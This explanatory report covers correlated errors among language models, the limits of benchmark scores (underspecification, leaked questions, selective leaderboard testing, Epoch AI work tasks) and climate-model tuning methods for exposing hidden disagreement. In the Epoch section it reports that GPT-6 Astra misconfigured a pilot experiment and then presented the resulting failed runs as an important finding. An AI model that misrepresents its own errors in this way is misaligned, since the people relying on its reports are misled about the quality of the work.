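More recent studies have found similar overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well three leading models from different companies judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that different models' errors correlated at 0.59. At that correlation, averaging 30 models reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

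Some measures exaggerate how similar models' answers are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When an event surprises everyone, all the forecasts miss in the same direction, so even independent forecasters will have correlated errors.

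Models also converge on questions that have no correct answer. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 short prompts, eight times each. When asked to name a tree in one word, the models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of the responses. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

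People's answers vary more than the models' do. In 20 categories for which Parikh had human data, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of people's first responses. The comparison is rough, because the people were American undergraduates, mostly from around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could.

### How both findings can be true

Yang and Wang find that models fall far short of perfect agreement, while Kim and Goel and their colleagues find that models agree far more often than they would if their answers were independent.

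Phi and DeepSeek, which Luo and colleagues picked out for their differences, are a good example. The table compares their actual results with those expected if each model kept its score but their errors were independent.

| Questions | Actual | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,167 | 1,829 |
| Only Phi right | 1,086 | 1,424 |
| Only DeepSeek right | 1,072 | 1,410 |
| Both wrong | 1,436 | 1,098 |

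The two models fail together on about 340 more questions than independence predicts, and they still have different results on more than 2,000.

The HELM data that Kim and colleagues used also show both disagreement and shared errors. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer to about 69 per cent of the questions and disagreed on the rest. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

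Differences in difficulty between questions can produce part of the overlap, even if the models have no other connection. Suppose that two models answer the easy half of a benchmark perfectly, and that each has an independent 60 per cent chance of answering each question in the other half correctly. Both score 80 per cent. They fail together on 8 per cent of the questions, twice as many as independence across the whole benchmark predicts. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of these shared failures, they disagree on 27 per cent of all questions, which is in the middle of the range that Yang and Wang found for strong models on MMLU-Pro.

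Question difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models had answered them correctly and found about the same κ at every level, with a slight increase for the hardest questions.

Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. If models that fail a question choose its three wrong options 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, two unrelated models that both fail will pick the same one 54 per cent of the time, which is close to the 60 per cent on HELM. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates each pair's expected overlap from the wrong answers that the other models chose. This shows which pairs are unusually alike, but it also removes any error that all the models share, because it treats a popular wrong answer as expected.

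*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the practical effect of both findings in a test of 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the models differed widely in which questions they got right. But those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

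*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the internal activity of 14 models on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity was 0.88 in the earlier layers, which process the question, and 0.27 in the later layers, which prepare the answer. This would fit models that process questions in similar ways but give different answers. However, pairs of untrained models with random weights scored 0.86, higher than the 0.61 for trained pairs. The high similarity in the early layers may therefore come more from the models' architecture than from what they learned.

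### Does the likeness come from shared targets or shared data?

Tuning to a benchmark pushes models towards the same correct answers, but it doesn't favour any particular wrong answer. Shared errors are therefore unlikely to result directly from shared targets. Shared training text is a more natural explanation. If many web pages repeat a mistake, models trained on those pages may all repeat it too.

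Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain why shared errors rise with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error, and accurate models would do this more often than weak ones. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models it studied got wrong. Independent errors would produce almost no such questions. Some of the 160 may be hard, but others may have a wrong key.

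Benchmark targets can also influence the choice of training data. The K2 Team chose its mixture of training text by forecasting scores on 13 benchmarks. If other developers choose their text in a similar way, sharing a target may lead them to use similar text.

Models agree even on questions without a correct answer, which favours shared data as the explanation, since no answer key could have produced that agreement. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models picked as most important in 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted on the same pages for their own purposes. After allowing for sentence position and length, the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. Pairs of models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024. Part of the gap between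 models and readers may come from the method, because the models all followed the same instruction and ranked every sentence, while the readers did neither.

Parikh's results indicate that the similarity begins with the text used in pre-training. Parikh tested four series of models whose developers had published copies from each stage of training. Given a short list of the most common answers in each category, the models that had only been through pre-training ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

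The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example conversations. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, it raised the share of answers that matched the favourite from 23 to 54 per cent, and later stages added little. Part of this increase came from the model learning to answer in the requested form. Later training can apparently also make answers less alike. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model came from the same pre-training run, but their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories.

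Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions than among those that had only been pre-trained, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. They also compared two Falcon3 models with different architectures. The two were more similar to each other than the one with the less common architecture was to models from other developers, which suggests that architecture affects similarity less than data and training methods do.

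These results suggest that models share errors because they share data, including the data used after pre-training, but none of these studies varied the data and the target separately. To do so, researchers could train some small models on one collection of text and others on a different collection. Within each group, they would select half of the models by their scores on one benchmark and half by their scores on another, keeping the rest of the training the same. They would then measure κ on new questions with carefully checked answers. The target would be responsible if models trained on different text but selected on the same benchmark shared unusually many errors, and the data would be responsible if the overlap depended only on the text.

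Developers could get partial evidence with less work by measuring how alike their candidate versions were before and after they chose which to keep. They could also compare how alike models are on a popular benchmark and on new questions of the same difficulty. If tuning contributes to the likeness, models tuned to the benchmark should be more alike on it than on the new questions.

Where the training data are public, researchers can also search them for the source of a shared answer, as Parikh did for "serendipity". Olmo 3.1 never produced the word in 199 attempts after pre-training, but after supervised fine-tuning the word was its most common answer, at 14 per cent. "Serendipity" appeared in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of those examples featured an imaginary random-word tool, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often. Removing those examples and repeating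 the training would show whether they were the cause.

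## Do equal benchmark scores carry over to other work?

People expect different things from a benchmark score. Some expect a model to score about as well on new questions of the same kind. Others expect only that the higher-scoring of two models will also do better elsewhere, and some treat models with equal scores as interchangeable. One of these expectations can hold while another fails. If every model loses ten points on a new test, for instance, the ranking carries over but the scores do not. Rankings carry over fairly well when the models' scores are far apart, but models with equal scores are often not interchangeable.

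### One model trained 100 times

The cleanest test of interchangeability used models that started out almost identical. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by today's standards. Fine-tuning here meant training each copy further on one particular task. All the copies began with the same pre-trained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small component that picks the answer.

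In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". The training examples came from a large collection called MNLI, and the standard test used 9,815 other examples from it.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. They also gave mostly the same answers. On average, a pair of copies agreed on 93.1 per cent of the examples, and there were 6,526 examples that every copy got right and 526 that every copy got wrong. From these results alone, the copies would seem to have learned the same thing.

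McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies a second test, HANS, which uses sentences on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. A model that relies on this shortcut will conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on HANS.

| Test | Lowest of 100 copies | Highest of 100 copies |
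|---|---|---|
| Standard test (MNLI) | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, sentences that defeat the word-overlap shortcut | 5% | 55% |
| HANS, only those with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |

The copies performed fairly consistently on five of the six main categories in HANS. They differed most on the sixth, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut usually works on MNLI, so a copy that relied on it could score as well there as one that relied on grammar.

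*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies fell into two groups. One group used grammatical features, while the other treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. Juneja and colleagues, whose 2022 work the paper cites, found that the two groups occupy separate regions of the space of possible weights. Training had therefore reached two kinds of solution, and chance determined which one each copy reached.

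The copies' equal scores carried over to new examples from the same collection, but not to the differently built examples in HANS. Unlike the previous section's models, which often reached equal scores with different answers, the copies also mostly gave the same answers as one another on that collection. That agreement did not carry over to HANS either.

HANS concentrates on the sentences where the two solutions differ, so the copies would presumably differ less in ordinary use. Even the best copy scored only a little above chance on the swapped sentences. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found similar variation in a different kind of network from BERT. Weber and colleagues trained 50 copies of that network to replace symbols. Every copy scored above 99 per cent on the standard test, while scores on the most variable of the other tests ranged from nearly 0 to over 90 per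 cent.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on other data. Some of them may work for the right reasons, but the procedure does not select for them, so it returns an arbitrary model.

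One of their simple examples closely resembles the trade-off between forcing and sensitivity in climate models. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the number of people whom an infected person infects per day at the start, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible,

daily growth rate of infections = β − 1/D.

Case counts from the first weeks give the growth rate, but many combinations of β and D produce the same rate. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, people might be infectious for 5 days and infect 0.3 others a day, or be infectious for 20 days and infect 0.15 a day. Both fit the early data, but without countermeasures the first epidemic would eventually infect about 58 per cent of the population and the second about 94 per cent.

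D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predicting illness from health records. They changed an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting weights, and checked that the standard score stayed the same. They then tested the models in ways that matter in practice. For example, models that detected eye disease in photographs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The team found signs of underspecification in every application.

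Training data also commonly reward the wrong behaviour, which is a different problem from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so any model trained to score as well as possible would learn to use them. Comparing several such models would not expose the shortcut, because they would all use it.

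Each of these systems learned one narrow task. A current language model learns from far more varied text, which may rule out many crude shortcuts. But people also use it for far more purposes, and a benchmark covers only a few of them.

### Leaked questions

The BERT copies differed only by chance, since nobody had tried to raise their scores. Developers who compete on a benchmark can raise their scores in ways that add little to the wider ability it is supposed to measure.

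The simplest way for a model to earn a benchmark score that doesn't carry over to other work is to see the questions in training, which often happens by accident. Developers gather much of their training text from the web, which contains benchmark questions and their answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics that had been public since 2021. They commissioned about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, from human writers who did not use language models. The new problems matched the old ones in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them.

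Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families lost points at almost every size. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Two models with equal scores on the old problems could therefore differ by several points on the new ones, although for most models the old score was a reasonable guide to the new one.

If a model has memorised a text, it assigns that text an unusually high probability. Models that gave the old questions a higher probability tended to lose more points, but this relation explained only about a third of the variation, so memorisation was probably not the only cause. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that some developers may have selected model versions by their GSM8K scores or trained on problems written in a similar style.

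Leakage also affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers long used to compare leading models. In each task, a model has to fix a real fault in open-source software, and automatic tests check the result. The projects and the original programmers' fixes are public. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, concluded that it was no longer useful for measuring progress. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

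OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found faulty tests in nearly 60 per cent of them, about 82 tasks. Some of these tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so a programmer who repaired the fault correctly could fail, while a model that had memorised the original fix would pass. Someone who repaired all 500 faults correctly might therefore score as little as 84 per cent. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could reflect more memorisation of the benchmark rather than greater skill.

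### Practice on the form of the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train a model on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this *training on the test task* and argue that it distorts comparisons between models. It breaks no rule, and is like working through practice papers before an exam.

Researchers tested more than 50 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Models released after November 2023 scored higher on both than older models trained with the same amount of computation. Most of this advantage, which had looked like evidence of better training methods, disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra training, on multiple-choice questions before MMLU and on worked mathematics problems before GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones.

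Another of their comparisons changed only the form of the questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, often test a model by checking which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no clear advantage in this form, but they did better when the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. Both forms required the same knowledge, so the advantage seems to have come largely from familiarity with lettered options.

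Practice with a test's format can make up for a lack of knowledge. Suppose one model knows less than another but has had much more practice with multiple-choice questions. The two can then get equal scores on MMLU. Someone who asks both for a written explanation will see the difference in knowledge, because practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't help there.

Training a model on school mathematics problems makes it more useful to customers who want it to solve them, and the improvement carries over to other problems of that kind. However, the higher score does not show that the model reasons better in general.

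### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers also raise scores by training several versions of a model and keeping the best. How much of the gain carries over depends on whether the versions really differ in ability. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) tested this by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise when two sentences mean the same thing.

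For the smaller BERT, the 15 per cent of runs that scored best on one set of questions scored only 0.09 percentage points above average on another set. The paper estimates how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar questions, where luck with particular questions would have no effect.

| Spread between runs (standard deviation) | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| On the actual test | 0.80 points | 2.24 points |
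| With unlimited questions (estimate) | 0.21 points | 2.08 points |
| Share of the variance on the test that reflects real differences | 7% | 86% |

The smaller model's best run scored highest mostly by luck. The larger model's runs differed by more than luck, so choosing the best of them should bring a lasting improvement on questions of that kind.

Selection can also distort a public ranking. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by the users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions received scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above the average.

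Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena to check how much chance affects scores. The copies scored 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had optimised for conversation reached second place on the Arena leaderboard. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the Arena added it.

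Large companies also collected many more of the Arena's questions and votes than smaller developers did. To test the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different amounts of them. The model's win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training data. Its score on MMLU, which consists of exam questions, did not improve.

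The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and argued that private testing helps developers find the version people prefer. That may be true, but the version people prefer in short conversations may not be the best at longer or more technical work.

### Two leading models at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks that its own staff do and judges their work by the standards it applies to employees.

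*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent.

Epoch's earlier round, in October, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

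Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that a model's score on a task is the percentage of Epoch's listed requirements that its work meets. These are the requirements Epoch would expect an employee's work to meet. A model that scores 65 per cent has still failed the task, because Epoch would reject the work or send it back for revision.

In one October task, GPT-6 Astra set up a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement.

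| Models compared | Epoch's benchmark index | Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 169 and 166 | 65% and 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | About equal | 65% and 82% |

The October models tied on the work tasks despite slightly different index scores, but their November successors differed widely on the work tasks despite having the same index score. The October and November percentages are comparable only to the extent that the tasks stayed the same, and Epoch changes its tasks as models improve. It had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

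With only 11 tasks, a gap of 17 points could partly be luck. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of 17 would be suggestive but not conclusive. A single attempt at each task adds to the uncertainty, because the same model might score differently on a second attempt.

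The size of the gap also depends on how Epoch scores the work. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task in November, so Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would have tied at zero if Epoch had counted only work that met it. The 17-point gap matters most to someone who plans to correct a model's work, since work that meets more of the requirements should usually need less correction.

Fable 5.2's lead doesn't mean it is better at work in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 specialist tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it was weak at software engineering.

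Even among benchmarks, which of two models scores higher can depend on the subject. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it at 166 on Epoch's overall index and Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra's overall lead came from other subjects, including mathematics, where its score of 170 was a record.

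### Why scores on many benchmarks rise together

Benchmark scores are still informative, because a model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of dozens of models on several common benchmarks. They summarised each model's scores with a single number, chosen to reproduce as much of the variation in all the scores as possible. These numbers accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation.

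If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single number could do this. The simplest explanation is that larger models trained on more and better text improve at many things at once. Developers could also raise the scores together by tuning to all the popular benchmarks, but tuning is less likely to explain progress on work that is expensive to test and hard to train for.

In one such test, the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt 240 freelance projects, such as designing jewellery or drawing floor plans, and human judges compare the results with what paid professionals delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test first came out. Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. All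 three surpassed every earlier model, although part of the improvement may have come from better software around the models. Newer models have therefore improved at paid work as well as at benchmarks, though from a very low level.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) found a second pattern in benchmark scores. After allowing for general ability, Anthropic's Claude models tended to do relatively well on long tasks that require tools and relatively badly on mathematics and images. Epoch's tasks are mostly long and require tools, so this pattern may explain part of Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

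Two models with the same benchmark score can differ widely at other work, even if benchmark scores and performance at that work are strongly correlated across all models. Suppose that performance at some kind of work has a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, weak and strong, and a correlation of 0.9 with a benchmark index. By the variance rule used earlier for climate models, performance among models with the same index would still have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Two such models would differ by about 10 points on average, and roughly one pair in six would differ by 17 points or more.

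Correlations across many models are therefore little help with the choice most buyers face. A buyer rarely needs an index to choose between a current leading model and a small one from 2023. Choosing between two leading models is harder, and the index leaves out much of what separates them.

### When rankings survive a new test

Researchers have also studied whether models keep their ranking when tested on new questions of the same kind. In the best-known study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition models. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could.

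Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and those that had gained most on the old test usually gained at least as much on the new one. If years of tuning had merely fitted the models to the old photographs, the most recent models should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues thought accuracy more likely fell because the new photographs were slightly harder.

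This result is consistent with the BERT experiment. Recht and colleagues compared models with a wide range of scores on the same type of question, whereas McCoy and colleagues compared models within about one percentage point of each other and changed the type of question. A ranking is more likely to hold when scores differ widely and the type of question stays the same, so a stable ranking was unlikely in the BERT experiment.

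The Center for AI Safety found a similar split between ranking and level when it tried to replace human judges of freelance work with an AI judge. It set the AI judge's threshold to pass about 3 per cent of projects by four earlier models, matching the human rate, and then tested the judge on two newer models.

| Projects judged acceptable | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
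| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it passed more than twice as many of the newer models' projects as they did. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the design file to notice this. Matching the overall pass rate on earlier models did not ensure that the AI judge could recognise such work.

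### Giving every model the same preparation

If uneven training on benchmark-style questions distorts model rankings, rankings from different benchmarks should agree more once every model has trained on the same questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They first ranked the models without additional training. They then trained every model on example questions from each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark, and compared the two sets of rankings.

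They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is

τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order.

A value of 1 means that two benchmarks rank all the models identically, and 0 means that they agree on the order of only half the pairs of models, as expected by chance. The average rose from about 0.5 without preparation to about 0.75 with it. Two benchmarks therefore put about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order without preparation and nearly 88 per cent with it, so they disagreed on about half as many pairs.

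Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that a model's ability to predict ordinary text before the preparation was a good guide to its results afterwards. This suggests that the preparation revealed existing differences in general ability, rather than creating this agreement by making the models more alike.

In this experiment, a model's potential carries over to other work, meaning how well it can do a task after training for it. A company needs to know this if it plans to train an open model further on its own data. But most people use a model as the developer released it, so the results they get also depend on which tasks the developer trained it for. A model with great potential but little training in writing contracts may write worse contracts than a less capable model that has been trained to write them.

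## How can hidden disagreement be exposed?

Models that agree on a temperature curve or a benchmark score can still differ in ways that matter to their users. Climate modellers can look for these differences by keeping many model versions that fit the observations, tuning to invented data, and holding back a well-chosen observation from tuning. They can also publish their tuning targets so readers know which agreements to discount. Language model developers can do much the same.

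### Keep every version that fits

Tuning usually ends with a single version of a model, even if others would have fitted as well. An automatic search for the best fit has the same drawback. Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections* that adding or removing one measure of fit can lead the search to select a completely different version. They recommend history matching, which rules out settings that clearly fail and keeps all the rest.

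Kimpton, Challenor and Salter (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models*, demonstrate the method on a small simulation of wolves and sheep. The unknown settings are the rates at which the two species reproduce, and the target is the time until the wolves die out. They first run the simulation at 30 combinations of the two rates, ten times each because chance affects the outcome. From these runs they build an emulator, a fast statistical formula that predicts the result for other combinations and estimates its own error. They can then calculate, for any combination,

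implausibility = |observed value − predicted value| ÷ combined uncertainty,

where the combined uncertainty covers errors in the observation, the simulation and the emulator. They discard combinations above a threshold, commonly 3, run the simulation at new points among those that remain, and repeat. Each round is called a wave.

Suppose a climate model should send about 240 watts per square metre back to space, and the combined uncertainty is 5. A setting with a predicted value of 258 has an implausibility of 3.6, so the modeller discards it. A setting with a predicted value of 250 has an implausibility of 2, so the modeller keeps it. If the emulator were less accurate and the combined uncertainty were 12, the setting at 258 would have an implausibility of only 1.5, and the modeller would keep it until a later wave.

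A surviving setting is therefore not necessarily a good one, as Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) stress in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, which applies history matching to particle physics. Their models have around 20 parameters, and separate regions of the possible values can fit the data equally well. A search for the best fit often finds only one of these regions. History matching can also eliminate every setting, which shows that the model cannot reproduce the data.

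Hourdin and colleagues used history matching on a French climate model, IPSL-CM6A-LR, whose official CMIP6 version had taken a long time to tune by hand. They varied 18 settings in the atmosphere and compared the results with 14 measures of the present climate, of which 11 were flows of sunlight and heat and three were rainfall. The three waves of matching used 630 two-year simulations of the atmosphere alone. Nine versions met all the criteria. The team chose four with contrasting sensitivities and ran them with a full ocean.

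Two of the four had visible faults. One had too few clouds, and the other had a very weak Atlantic overturning circulation that kept weakening. The remaining two represented the present climate about as well as the official version, but they had the lowest and highest sensitivities of the four.

| Version | Climate sensitivity (°C) | Years to warm by 5.5 °C after CO₂ quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Low-sensitivity version | 3.7 | 65 |
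| Official version | 4.6 | 33 |
| High-sensitivity version | 5.3 | 17 |

Hourdin and colleagues think that the centre could just as easily have submitted either of these versions to CMIP6 if it had come across them during tuning. This one model's versions span about half the range of sensitivities across all CMIP models. Most centres submit only one or two versions, so the CMIP range probably understates the uncertainty. The hidden disagreement was mostly about how much the planet warms. Once the versions had warmed by the same amount, their maps of temperature and rainfall change looked much alike.

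The experiment did not test whether the new versions reproduce twentieth-century warming, and some of them may not. Even the official version matched the observed trend in only 5 of 33 simulations, which differed just in their starting conditions. In those five, a slow natural oscillation offset part of the warming.

The number of surviving versions also depends on how much error the modeller tolerates, which is partly a judgement. Because all the versions use the same formulas, history matching cannot show what a different treatment of clouds would have produced.

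### Tune to invented data

Nobody knows the true values of a climate model's settings, and some settings have no exact counterpart in nature, so a modeller who finds a good fit can't check whether the settings are right. Modellers can work around this by choosing some settings, running the model to produce artificial observations, and then trying to recover the settings from those observations alone.

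Paul and Proistosescu (2026) did this in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*. Their model simulates one vertical column of the atmosphere over the southern Great Plains of the United States. It uses the same formulas for clouds, rain and aerosols as CAM6, the atmosphere model in the earlier experiments on cloud feedback. They treated the default values of 31 settings as the truth. They then ran up to 500 versions with other values and used an emulator to predict the results of 10,000 more.

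The best versions reproduced the vertical profile of cloud almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 0.01 in the fraction of sky covered, but their settings were scattered across the permitted ranges. Only two or three settings in each version were close to their true values, and which ones were close varied between versions.

More data did not solve the problem. Paul and Proistosescu fitted seven variables together, including humidity, temperature and the energy balance, and the settings were still wrong. Using changes over time as well as averages did not help, nor did lengthening the record from 15 days to 120. With 60 days of data, some fits were nearly exact even though the settings were off by 0.3 to 0.4 on a normalised scale. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by about 0.4 on the same measure, so if the scale spans each setting's full range, these fits did little to narrow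 down the settings.

Flows of sunlight and heat were among the easiest variables to match and among the least informative about the settings. Yet most modelling centres treat the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere as a decisive target. The column covers only one place, so the result may not hold globally, but it suggests that a model can meet this target with many combinations of settings whose errors offset each other.

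A Bayesian method did better. It estimates how probable each combination of settings is, given the data, instead of picking a single best one. For the nine most influential settings, the error fell to between 0.1 and 0.2. Part of this improvement may come from the choice of settings, since influential ones are the easiest to recover. For at least one setting, which controls the extra warmth of rising air, the method gave a narrow range of probable values, and the true value was far outside it.

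*Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models* describes a similar exercise that uses history matching on a toy climate model with fast and slow parts. Tuning the two parts separately left more than one plausible set of parameter values.

In tests of this kind, failure is more informative than success. The invented observations contain no measurement error, and they come from the same model the modeller is tuning, so its formulas are exactly right. A method that cannot find the true settings here is unlikely to find them with real data, but one that succeeds may still fail when the formulas are also wrong.

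### Hold back a quantity that separates the parts

If modellers suspect that two effects offset each other, they can look for an observation in which the effects combine differently. In the simplified equations used earlier, tuned models agree on s − c, where s is the effect of sensitivity and c the effect of aerosol cooling. They can still differ on another observable, s − wc, and the further w is from 1, the more they differ. The two models from the earlier worked example, with sensitivities of 2 and 4.5 °C, show how much the choice of observation matters.

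| Possible test | Less sensitive model | More sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Heat entering the ocean after 0.7 °C of warming (W/m²) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Past warming, north minus south (°C) | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Warming per extra W/m² of greenhouse forcing while aerosols stay level (°C) | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Ocean heat would be a poor test for this pair, however accurately scientists measured it. The contrast between the hemispheres separates the models, as it did in CMIP6, and so does warming during a period when aerosols hardly change.

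The difference between the models also has to be large compared with natural variation and errors in the observations. Beadling, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) write in *Observational Data for Next-Generation Climate Model Evaluation* that a simulated and an observed variable can have the same name and units but represent different things. Such a mismatch can look like a fault in the model, so they recommend checking for it and comparing models with several observational datasets.

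History matching can help find a suitable test. A modeller can run the surviving versions, list the quantities on which they differ most, and pick one that scientists can measure well. Ideally, that quantity's w should also be close to the w of the projection people care about. A test with the same w depends on the same combination of effects, so agreement on the test should carry over to the projection.

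This method works best for compensation that the modeller already suspects. A model can pass the test for sensitivity and aerosols and still contain other errors that cancel. An error common to all the models can also distort the result. For example, Armour and colleagues showed that nearly all the models had the wrong pattern of sea temperatures, which made the warming trend since 1981 a weaker test of sensitivity than it had seemed.

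### Publish the tuning targets

Readers can treat an observation as an independent check only if they know the developers did not tune the model to it. Beadling and colleagues summarise their advice for evaluating CMIP7 models in 17 recommendations, but none is to separate the observations used in tuning from the rest.

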